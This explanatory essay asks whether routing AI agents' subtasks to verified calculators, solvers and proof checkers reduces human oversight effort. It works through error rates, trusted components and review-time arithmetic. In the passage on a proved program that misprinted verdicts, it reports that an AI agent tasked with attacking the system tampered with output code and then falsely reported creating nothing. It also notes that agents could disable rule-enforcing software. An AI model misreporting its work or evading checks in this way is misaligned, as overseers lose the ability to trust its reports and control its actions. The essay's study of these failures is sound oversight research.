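# Does routing subtasks to deterministic verified components reduce the oversight burden for AI agents?

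## How the work is divided and what the division is meant to save

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages and changing records. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as having some autonomy, being able to perceive and change their surroundings, and using tools where the goal requires them. In many agents, the language model interprets the request, because requests arrive in ordinary language, and conventional programs handle the subtasks that have exact answers. A calculator works out a sum, a solver finds a schedule that satisfies every constraint, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Engineers can test such programs and sometimes prove properties of them. The division is meant to leave the people who supervise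 the agent with less to take on trust and less to examine.

The model hands work to a program through a tool call. The developer gives the model a list of operations and the input format for each. When the model outputs a request in that format, other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives only the developer's description of the tool and the result, not the tool's code. The model normally determines whether to call a tool and which one to call.

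### A late fee in four steps

Suppose a company asks its agent what late fee a customer owes. The agent has the contract, an invoice for $12,000 that is four months overdue, and a calculator that somebody has proved correct for simple interest. The contract sets simple interest of 1.5% per month on overdue amounts, so the fee is

12,000 × 0.015 × 4 = $720.

Producing the answer takes four steps. In *routing*, the model decides to send the sum to the calculator instead of answering it itself. In *formalization*, it translates the contract and the invoice into the exact input the calculator accepts, here a principal of 12,000, a rate of 0.015 per month, and a period of four months. In *computation*, the calculator does the multiplication. In *reporting*, the model reads the result and turns it into an answer or a next action, such as sending a new invoice. Only the computation is done by the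 verified program, so the model can make a mistake in any of the other three steps even when the calculator works perfectly.

| What happens | Input to the calculator | Calculator's result | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | $12,000, 1.5% per month, 4 months | $720 | The late fee is $720 |
| Routing error | None | None | The late fee is $736.36 |
| Formalization error | $12,000, 1.5% per year, 4 months | $60 | The late fee is $60 |
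| Reporting error | $12,000, 1.5% per month, 4 months | $720 | The total due is $720 |

In the routing error, the model skips the calculator and writes down its own figure, which in this example includes monthly compounding. In the formalization error, the model reads 1.5% as a yearly rate, and the calculator correctly returns $60 for a third of a year. In the reporting error, the calculator correctly returns $720 in interest, but the model presents that as the whole debt, which is actually $12,720.

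All of these are *silent errors*, which produce a normal-looking result and don't stop the process. A *loud error* halts the process or raises a message. If the model sends the words "one and a half percent" to a calculator that accepts only numbers, the call fails and the model or a person has to try again, but no customer gets billed the wrong amount because of it. The calculator can't catch the mistaken yearly rate this way, because 1.5% a year is a valid interest rate. A *faithful* translation would preserve the meaning of the contract, but the calculator can't check for that because it doesn't receive the contract.

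### Deterministic, verified, and right for the purpose

Discussions of these designs often group determinism, verification and correctness for the user's purpose, but these are different properties. A *deterministic component* always gives the same output for the same input. A *verified component* is a program that someone has proved to meet a written *specification*, the precise statement of what it must do. The term also covers a program whose answers are each confirmed by a proved checker, using evidence (a *certificate*) that comes with the answer. Neither determinism nor verification ensures that the output is correct for what the user wanted.

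Determinism is the weakest of these guarantees, because a deterministic component can be consistently wrong. A program that returns $60 for every invoice is deterministic. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes an agent that decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim. A language model translates the policy's terms into formal logic once, a smaller model extracts the facts of each claim, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) makes the decision. On a set of travel claims, the agent's results did not vary between runs, but it was right only 72.94% of the time.

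Verification is far stronger, but it is always relative to the specification. If the agent uses a calculator proven to compute *compound* interest when the contract calls for simple interest, the late fee comes out at $736.36, which is wrong even though the proof is correct. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs while a human reviews the specifications. After review, the system blocks the agents from changing a specification. Philipp acknowledges that this guards only against tampering: "A wrong specification can be frozen." *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that verification methods in general can establish that a program matches its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures the intent. It is hard to see how a proof alone could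 close this gap, because someone must first write the user's intent as a formal specification, and the mistake happens in that step.

### Why nobody simply verifies the model

Proving that the language model itself reads contracts and multiplies correctly is difficult, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs of only ten tokens, and a contract runs to thousands. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in general, when the inputs are all strings up to some length, a verifier that can only query the model from outside must, in the worst case, try every one.

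That bound can't be the whole explanation, since a calculator also accepts an astronomical number of inputs. But the calculator's core is a line of code that multiplies three numbers, and a verifier can replace those numbers with symbols to prove something about every input at once. A language model has billions of numerical weights and no such line. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a small model of a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a forum post by a writer sympathetic to formal methods, calls applying them to the learned component a "nonstarter", because even the most promising proofs so far, for toy problems in toy models, scale too poorly with the model's size.

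Researchers can verify neural networks within limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between verification tools and still describe the field's central task as an open problem. A typical question in the contest is whether any change to a given image, up to a fixed small size, can make a classifier change its label. Each question needs exact conditions on the input and the output. Nobody knows how to write "reads the contract correctly" in that form, and a faster tool would not solve that problem.

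### The part that has to be trusted

The alternative is to leave the model unverified and design the system so that as little as possible depends on it. Computer security has worked this way for decades. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, a report from the research organization MITRE, described how to build an operating system that keeps users from information they aren't authorized to see. The designer identifies every function on which protection depends, separates those functions from the rest of the system, and isolates them against tampering. Nibaldi called the result a "Trusted Computing Base" and required that it "above all, be verifiable". "Trusted" here means that security depends on these parts, not that they deserve trust, and keeping the base small makes it easier to check whether they do.

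Some proof programs in mathematical logic have a similar design. In Edinburgh LCF, written by the computer scientist Robin Milner, only a small *kernel* could create theorems, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*. The elaborate routines that search for proofs sit outside the kernel. In HOL Light, one of LCF's descendants, the kernel takes up only several hundred lines of code, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). A bug in the outer routines cannot produce a false theorem. At worst, as *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains for the related prover Isabelle/HOL, it causes an error message when the kernel rejects a bad proof. *ProofSketcher* (2026) replaces those outer routines with a language model that makes proposals, while only the kernel and its checkers are trusted.

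A proof kernel works because the statement to prove is fixed before the untrusted search begins, and the kernel can check the finished proof against it in full. In the late-fee case, the model also writes the problem that the calculator solves. It enters 12,000 at 0.015 for four months, and no later step checks those inputs against the contract.

The *trusted part* of a system is everything that must work correctly for the final result to be right and that nothing else checks. For the late fee, it includes the calculator's specification, the machinery that runs the calculator, and the model's routing, reading of the contract and report. It no longer includes the model's multiplication, because the calculator does that. If a reviewer compares the calculator's input with the contract, the reviewer's care replaces the model's reading of the contract in the trusted part.

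Nibaldi had already encountered this limit. A small base can stop a user from reading a forbidden file even if the other software misbehaves. But to guarantee that users always get the service they are entitled to, Nibaldi wrote, the entire system would have to operate correctly, including the applications. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) make the same distinction between blocking forbidden actions and guaranteeing correct results for AI agents. They treat the language model as untrusted and route its proposed actions through a small trusted base: a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels and tracks sensitive information, adapters that run the tools, and an audit log. If those parts work, text that an attacker plants in a document may still lead the model to propose a forbidden action, but the action will not run.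 Bhattarai and Vu claim this only for authorization. An agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. Similarly, such a base could stop the agent from billing a customer whose account it has no right to touch, but it would let the $60 fee through.

### What overseers are supposed to save

*Oversight burden* means the human effort needed to keep the risk of an undetected error or unwanted action below a chosen level. The definition fixes a level because otherwise anyone could cut the effort to zero by accepting more risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures, and that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to step in before harm occurs, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of that report,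 said that agents can work on a problem for hours or days (*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Supervision already limits the use of AI. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures in which engineers use AI for about 60% of their work but can fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks.

The argument for dividing the work is that it takes tasks requiring exactness away from the model, the component people find hardest to check. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says such designs keep the model's flexibility with language while deterministic components handle correctness and side effects, which makes the system easier to audit. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff examined 50 recorded runs of a simulated airline agent based on the model Qwen3 and found seven failures, three of which came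 from misapplying the airline's written policy. In one, the agent compared the dates but ignored the times, so it concluded that a booking more than 24 hours old was still within the 24-hour cancellation window. Stronger models will make this mistake less often, but a few lines of code would prevent it entirely.

Peer and Stabinger also argue that their design saves human effort, because experts can correct the formal version of a policy once, before the agent applies it to any number of claims. When Peer and Stabinger did this themselves for the travel policy, adding missing clauses and concepts and tightening vague definitions, accuracy rose from 72.94% to 87.17%.

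Critics can point to the same numbers, because the prover did not change between the two results. The whole gain came from people repairing the formalization, the step that the prover cannot check. Hatfield-Dodds makes the general objection about a far more ambitious proposal, to prove an AI system safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Someone must still show that the model is accurate, so the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, likewise contrasts such plans with the physical models that structural engineers use for bridges, which give much weaker guarantees.

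The objection also applies to the late fee, although neither critic opposes calculators and Hatfield-Dodds is happy to use conventional software wherever it does the job better. A reviewer can check the multiplication in a few seconds. Finding the interest clause in the contract and confirming that it means 1.5% per month takes much longer, and the calculator saves none of that time. But for a staff roster with thousands of constraints, the rules could easily be short and plain while the computation is far too large for any reviewer to redo by hand.

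## How to calculate the saving

A verified component might make the agent's answers more accurate, shrink the trusted part, or reduce the effort people spend on oversight. Each of these needs its own calculation, because one can improve without the others. For example, a company could send out far fewer wrong late fees and still pay its reviewers for the same hours.

### The chance that all four steps succeed

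Write *r* for the chance that the routing is right, and *f* for the chance that the formal input is right when the routing was. Let *c* be the chance that the computation is right when both earlier steps were, and *n* the chance that the report is right when all three earlier steps were. Then

chance that all four steps succeed = r × f × c × n.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct total even if the steps aren't independent, because each rate counts only the cases that were still correct on reaching that step.

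Suppose, using made-up rates, that the late-fee agent has no verified calculator. The model writes a short program for each invoice, and the program computes correctly 90% of the time (c = 0.90). With r = 0.98, f = 0.92 and n = 0.97, the chance of success is 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.787. A verified calculator raises c to nearly 1. If nothing else changes, the chance of success rises to about 0.98 × 0.92 × 1 × 0.97 = 0.875. The table shows where the first error would occur in 10,000 such cases.

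| Step with the first error | Model's own program | Verified calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 200 | 200 |
| Formalization | 784 | 784 |
| Computation | 902 | 0 |
| Reporting | 243 | 270 |
| Total | 2,129 | 1,254 |

The calculator removes 902 errors, but the total falls by only 875 because 27 of those cases then go wrong at the reporting step. Every remaining error comes from the language model, so a better calculator wouldn't help. Perfect formalization would raise the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.951. The gain from the calculator also depends on how often the model's own programs were wrong. If they had been right 99% of the time, the verified calculator would have added less than one percentage point.

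Some researchers already publish conditional rates of this kind. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to translate reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test into programs for a solver. With an earlier method, Logic-LM, 32.6% of the questions yielded a program that ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, for 19.6% overall. The new method samples 20 translations of each question, discards any for which the solver finds no possible answer or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. It raised these rates to 91.7% and 85.5%, for 78.4% overall.

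Accuracy quadrupled, but the share of all questions that got a wrong answer without warning barely changed, from 13.0% with the old method to 13.3% with the new one. Most of the old method's failures were visible. Among delivered answers, however, the share that were wrong without warning fell from 40% to 14.5%. An overseer needs both figures because an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish a crash from a plausible wrong answer.

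### Correlated errors and lucky ones

The formula fails if it uses each step's average accuracy over all cases. Suppose that in 100 contracts the model formalizes 90 correctly and reports 90 correctly, and that nothing else goes wrong. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 predicts 81 successes. The actual number is 90 if the same ten badly drafted contracts cause both kinds of error, and 80 if the errors fall on different contracts. The conditional rate for reporting is 100% in the first case and about 89% in the second, although the average is 90% in both.

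Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studies agents that make five linked decisions about sales tax, and treats the product of average rates only as a reference point. Failures do seem to cluster often within the same run. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides the work of language-model teams into four stages and finds that 67% of failed runs went wrong at two or more of them.

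The final answer can also be right when a step was wrong. If the model enters 3% per month for two months instead of 1.5% for four, the calculator still returns $720. The product r × f × c × n is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) studied how reasoning models work through mathematics, science and debate questions. It found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer, largely because 79.6% of the errors were in passages the model never used for its answer, such as abandoned attempts. The late-fee agent has no unused steps, so the relevant errors are those that did feed into an answer. Roughly three in ten of these still ended in a correct one. This is unreliable, because two errors that cancel on one invoice will usually not cancel on the next.

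Retries can also raise a step's success rate. Santos writes the rate after retries as p + (1 − p)q, where p is the original rate and q is the chance that the system detects and repairs a failure. If f is 0.92 and retries repair half of the formalization errors, f would rise to 0.96. Retries help only with loud errors, meaning those the system can detect.

### Do the other steps stay the same?

So far only c has changed. In practice, splitting the task may change the other rates too, and the alternative may be for the model to read the contract and answer directly, without formal input. If it answers correctly with probability d, a perfect component improves accuracy only when r × f × n is greater than d, ignoring errors that happen to produce the right answer.

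For strong models, this condition is hard to meet. Ni and colleagues found that the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.65% on the law-school questions by reasoning in ordinary language and 95.43% with the solver. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, built an agent that split mathematics problems into parts and checked the parts with a deterministic algebra program. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model on its own solved all 20 every time. Yin traces the losses mainly to how the model divided the problems. Twenty problems is a small test, but the agent did worse than the model alone in every run.

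Passing work from one step to the next can lose information. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of four model calls on mathematics problems. In the worst case, a small model, gemma-3-12B, got 15.0% right when each call received only the previous call's output and 55.5% when each also received the original problem. A single call got 79.5%. These chains contained no verified component, but a calculator also receives only the previous step's output, as does a reporting step that is given a number without the contract.

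Errors can also move from one decision to another. When Santos gave each of the five tax decisions to a separate model worker, errors starting at the choice of country fell from 23 to 6 in 200 runs, but errors starting at the last decision rose from 33 to 39. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works, Jarmak (2026) concludes that improvements measured at one layer often fail to reach the final result. The figure of 0.875 assumes that the other three rates hold, and only a test of the whole agent can establish whether they do.

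### Minutes per case

Human effort is a different sum. For each case, it is the total minutes a reviewer spends checking the steps, plus a share of the minutes spent verifying the component. That share is the one-off verification time divided by N, the number of cases the component will handle.

Again with illustrative numbers, suppose a reviewer takes 3 minutes to read the contract and invoice, 5 to redo the arithmetic, and 1 to check the report, for a total of 9. With a verified calculator the 5 minutes disappear, but a new minute appears. A reviewer who redid the sum from the contract would have noticed a wrong interest rate along the way. Once nobody redoes the sum, somebody has to compare the calculator's input with the contract directly. If verifying the calculator takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, the effort per case is

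3 + 1 + 1 + 2,000/N = 5 + 2,000/N.

This equals the original 9 minutes when N = 500. Below 500 cases, the company loses time. In general, the break-even number of cases is the one-off time in minutes divided by the net minutes saved per case.

| Number of cases | Before | After, if verification takes 2,000 minutes | After, if it takes 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 9 | 25 | 7 |
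| 500 | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Faster verification brings the break-even point forward, but it can't reduce the effort below 5 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for professional work in general. If review takes 27% of the time an expert would need for the whole task, reviewed work can be at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the model is instantaneous.

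Accuracy affects the saving because a person has to redo failed cases. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, estimates the time for a task as the model's time, plus review time, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the time a person needs to redo the work. If redoing a late fee takes 10 minutes, the earlier success rates add an average of 2.1 minutes per case before the split and 1.3 after it, which lowers the break-even point from 500 cases to about 410. The saving also depends on the number of reviewers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author puts in the effort of structuring an argument once, while everyone who checks it has to put in effort again. If two people must approve each late fee, the minutes per case double, and the calculator breaks even after 250 cases, ignoring rework.

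The one-off cost of specifying and verifying a component is falling quickly. *SpecAgent* (2026) cites a parser for security certificates that took five calendar months to specify and verify by hand. It reports that its automated method took about 28 minutes and $0.62 per program, though on different programs. In *Vero* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 cost $106 per fully verified code repository at an extra-high reasoning setting, and $464 at medium because it so rarely finished one at that setting.

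Larger components still take a lot of human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and at least 6,058 typed instructions, but nobody had to read the proofs because a proof checker checked them.

AI has mainly made the proof easier to produce. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that once an agent had a specification, also requiring a proof changed its token use by less than 6%. Somebody must still decide whether the specification is right. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI is moving human effort from writing specifications to reviewing them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that generative AI has changed how much it takes to produce proofs but has not, by itself, changed how much it takes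 to trust them. The 2,000 minutes may well fall to 200, but the time spent on the specification will probably be the last part to shrink.

### When the split saves little

If reading the documents in the illustration takes 7 minutes, the arithmetic 1 and the report 1, the total is still 9 minutes. After the split, the reviewer spends 7 minutes reading, 1 on the formal input and 1 on the report, which is also 9 minutes, plus a share of the verification effort. The split therefore saves no time, however many cases there are. The real late fee looks more like this version, whereas the staff roster is the opposite case, with less time spent reading and more spent checking the calculation.

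Frequent changes to a component cause a similar problem, because N then counts only the cases between one change and the next. If the company revises its fee rules every 200 cases and must spend the full 2,000 minutes each time, the effort is 15 minutes per case. If each revision needs only 400 minutes of new verification, the effort is 7 minutes per case, which is low enough for the split to save effort.

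New tasks are harder still. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) compares a verified tool to a laboratory analyzer, which technicians validate against reference standards and then don't recheck at every use. That works because the analyzer's task is fixed. A research agent gets a different task with every call, and people still have to review its choice of tool and inputs. A general-purpose solver does spread the effort of verifying it over many unrelated tasks, so N can be large even when no two requests are alike. But each request brings new formal constraints, and checking those could take far longer than the one minute in the late-fee example.

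### Less to trust, the same amount to do

How much time a smaller trusted part saves depends on what reviewers did before. If they used to redo the arithmetic, the calculator saves them 5 minutes. If they never checked it, the calculator saves them no time, but it improves safety by taking the model's arithmetic out of the trusted part. That may be worth more than the time saved in the first case.

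A proof can also spare a reviewer from reading code but add other material to read. With Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof, a reviewer no longer has to trust the kernel's code or the compiler. But to judge whether the main theorem states the right property, a careful reader would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions and an existing model of the processor. The kernel's code is 6,657 lines, and the processor model is much longer than that.

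Comparisons of effort are also misleading unless the remaining risk is the same. Suppose, again for illustration, that the earlier success rates hold and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in any step they check. Before the split, they spend 9 minutes per case and miss about 2.1 errors per 100 cases. Afterward, they spend 5 minutes, excluding the effort of verification, and miss about 1.3. They could check a little less carefully and still match the old risk, so comparing 9 minutes with 5 slightly understates the saving.

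Now suppose a manager decides that reviewers need only glance at the report because the calculator is verified. Effort falls to 1 minute per case, but missed errors rise to about 10 per 100, nearly all of them wrong inputs. The reviewers' timesheets would show the time saved but not the additional missed errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the pressure to automate pushes organizations in this direction, because running agents keeps getting cheaper while checking them does not. *Counting the Bandages* notes that GDPval's own estimate assumes perfect review, so it does not measure the errors that reviewers miss.

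## What a verified component guarantees and what must still be trusted

The calculations so far use a success rate of nearly 1 for a verified component. That is plausible for a calculator that multiplies three numbers. But the programs that could spare reviewers the most work, such as a solver that plans a staff roster, are large and change often, and proving them correct is rarely practical. With less effort, engineers can leave the solver unverified and verify a much smaller program that checks its answers.

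### Checking an answer without trusting the solver

If the solver returns a roster, a short program can check that it meets every constraint, regardless of how the solver found it. But if the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no roster meets all the constraints, there is no roster to check. If it returns "optimal", meaning that no better roster exists, checking the roster against the constraints doesn't confirm that claim. Yin notes a similar gap in automatic checks on algebra. Substituting 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution, but it doesn't reveal that −3 is missing.

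Trying every roster is no way out, since 300 yes-or-no decisions already allow about 10^90 of them. The solver therefore has to supply a certificate. Philipp gives a small example with two unknowns, x and y, and four clauses that must all hold. As a roster, let x mean that Ana works on Saturday and y that Ben does:

1. x or y (at least one of them works)
2. x or not y (Ben works only if Ana does)
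3. not x or y (Ana works only if Ben does)
4. not x or not y (they don't both work)

No roster satisfies all four. The certificate proves this in two steps, each of which adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it.

Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. The checker tests this step by setting x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x can't be false, and the checker accepts the new clause.

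Step 6 adds the *empty clause*, which no assignment can satisfy, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. This time the checker didn't set anything to false first, so the contradiction comes from the original four clauses.

Each step of the certificate lists the clauses to use and their order, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough to verify. As with a proof kernel, a bug in the untrusted program can leave the user without an answer, but it can't make the checker accept a false one. Certificates for real problems can be too large for a person to read. The largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes, but the verified checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one.

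The theorem behind that checker has the form

accepted ⟹ the input file describes a formula f, and f is unsatisfiable.

The theorem guarantees only that the checker never accepts a false claim of "unsatisfiable". A checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy it, and so would one that secretly copied its input to somebody else, as Philipp points out. An overseer who also worries about leaks or refusals needs a different theorem or a different check.

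### What one project removed from the trusted part

Philipp's project describes in unusual detail what such checkers achieve, starting with Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus translates a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program. Anyone who relies on Verus therefore also relies on z3, in which researchers have found dozens of bugs that produce false results.

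Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, modify z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. The agents also wrote the checkers. For most certificate formats they built a reference checker in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. An ordinary query counts as certified only if both checkers accept its certificate. z3 had helped verify the fast checkers, so Philipp then had the checkers certify z3's answers about the checkers themselves. This is not entirely circular, because the reference checkers rely on Isabelle's proof kernel, not on z3.

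The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 code packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate Isabelle-based checker handled the other 16, which involve fixed-width binary numbers. For each query, another tool confirmed that the text sent to z3 matched an intermediate version of the program inside Verus. In a separate test with clingo, a solver for planning and configuration problems, both checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 answers.

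Certification took little computing time. The 20 packages took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's own verification. The two totals are close only because Verus was very slow on one package. On the other 19, certification took ten minutes, about five times as long as verification.

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers, and no human read the code or the proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, which come to 2,546 lines in Isabelle and 2,538 in a version for Verus. That is about one line in 26. This ratio somewhat overstates the reduction in review, because many of the unread lines are proofs that wouldn't exist without verification.

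The specifications aren't all that remains in the trusted part:

| Still trusted | Lines | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Human review, tests against solvers |
| The same specifications rewritten for Verus | 2,538 | Human review, comparison tests |
| Parsers that read input files, and driver programs | 7,308 | Tests, and usually a second implementation |
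| Input and output code, including the code that prints verdicts | 1,150 | Tests, and a block on unapproved changes |
| Tools that enforce the project's rules | 1,357 | Tests |
| Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the front end and library of Verus, and clingo's preprocessor | Not counted | Mainly their use elsewhere |

The third, fourth and fifth rows add up to 9,815 lines that must work correctly but that no human read, nearly twice as many as the human reviewed. Philipp defends this by saying that tests or a second implementation cover each parser. One parser has no second implementation, and when a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of those 15 could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

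The part that no longer has to be trusted is still much larger than the part that does, at least among the components that Philipp measured. It includes z3 for every certified query, two other solvers, the last stage of Verus's translation, and everything the agents wrote or reported about their own work. An overseer no longer has to ask whether the agents were honest about the proofs, because a false proof will fail no matter who wrote it.

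Of the 20 packages, nine came from Philipp's own earlier tutorial, an agent wrote eight to try out Verus's features, and the remaining three are the checkers. The perfect score shows that the certificates cover the code the agents designed them for, and Philipp doesn't offer it as an estimate for other people's programs. Although the agents worked in separate sessions, almost all ran the same model, so they may well overlook the same mistake. Isabelle and the checkers catch such a mistake in a proof, but nothing similar protects the specifications or the trusted parsers.

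This seems to be a practical concern. To confirm Verus's translation, the agents had to define exactly what its intermediate language means. That definition went through six reviews, and four of them found errors, though the agents' own validation tool had reported full success each time. In the worst case, two trusted parsers split the same text differently, and a false claim was marked as certified.

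### Errors in solvers and in their checkers

Philipp's agents also compared widely used tools with the verified checkers and with one another. They found errors in five solvers that could produce a false "unsatisfiable" or a false "optimal", and errors in three proof checkers.

A few lines of input can trigger one z3 error. The input asks for a set B that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in every version the agents tried. Another solver, clasp, reported an optimal two-part cost of (1, 2) when a solution with (1, −2) existed. In staff scheduling, such an error would produce a roster that looked normal but cost more than necessary.

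The faulty proof checkers are perhaps more troubling, since their only purpose is to catch bad proofs. One of them, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8 because it treated the leading zero as a sign of base 8, as some programming languages do. It therefore accepted a one-line proof of a contradiction that did not exist. A companion program accepted a final step that cited no clauses at all. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all these bad certificates, which is good evidence that verifying the checker was worthwhile. Developers fixed several of the faults within three days of Philipp's report.

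In a subtler failure, the solver Sundance gave a wrong answer with a valid proof. Solver scripts can add a constraint and later withdraw it. One script adds the constraint x = 1, withdraws it, adds x = 2, and then checks whether the remaining constraints can be satisfied. They can, with x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and returned "unsatisfiable" with a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The verified checker correctly accepted the proof, which is sound but addresses a different problem from the one in the script.

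Philipp's remedy requires the checker to read the original problem itself and reject a certificate for any other problem. This works only when the original problem is written in a formal language, and the late-fee contract isn't written in one.

### A proved program that printed the wrong verdict

To test the proofs, Philipp's agents introduced errors into the verified code and ran Verus again. One altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and Verus still accepted the program because the proof covered the checker's internal decision but not the message it printed. Verus detected none of the six errors of this kind.

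The agents then extended the proof to the choice of message, and verification caught all 23 errors of this kind in a new test. But the code that sends the characters to the screen must still be trusted. In a later exercise, an AI agent instructed to attack the system altered that code so that it could print "verified" for a rejected certificate. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing. In response, Philipp locked the files so that any change to them stops the process.

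The same exercise tested the rest of the system. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforces the project's rules, for instance by stopping agents from editing approved specifications, had several gaps. Philipp closed them, but this software still runs with the same privileges as the agents, so an agent could disable it.

### Older evidence on verified software

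Two studies that predate AI agents found the same pattern in larger programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, and compares how the compiled versions behave. If the versions of a valid program behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in the widely used compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

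One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. The researchers found six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. In one, CompCert compared a negative number as if it had no sign, so a function returned 0 when it should have returned 1. Two more errors came from a description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. These errors were not silent, because the next program in the chain, the assembler, rejected the oversized numbers.

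The middle of a compiler rewrites programs to make them run faster, and it is hard to get right. Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in this part of GCC and at least 75 in this part of LLVM. They found none in the middle of CompCert, which the proofs cover, after about six years of processor time. In response to the study, CompCert's developers extended the proof to part of the front end. Later versions still had gaps, but according to a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, those gaps made the compiler stop with an internal error instead of producing wrong code.

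Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- 2 in the specifications;
- 3 in the verification tools.

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are difficult to implement. When they reviewed comparable unverified systems, they found many protocol bugs, even in mature products.

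Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from a false assumption about the outside world. One system expected a client's request to arrive in one piece, so when the network delivered it in several, the system tried to read a partial request and crashed. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, so many of them were easy to notice. The other two silently gave wrong results. In one, a server applied an update again when the network delivered it twice, so an old value could replace a newer one.

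The bugs in the specifications and the tools are less visible. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one system to disable its protection against executing a request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification never required that protection. In the same system, the build tool read the verifier's error count but ignored a second message that the underlying prover had crashed, so it would report any program as verified, even one that asserts something false. Philipp's misprinting checker had the same sort of failure nine years earlier.

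Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. But they examined the protocols closely, and the middle of CompCert was tested heavily with Csmith. The two studies support treating the core of a well-verified component as nearly perfect, but not the whole component as people install and run it. The weak area is small, which is encouraging for overseers. The pieces where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs were usually a few hundred lines long, and the team built tests that detect 13 of the 16.

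### What a reader must check when the kernel accepts a proof

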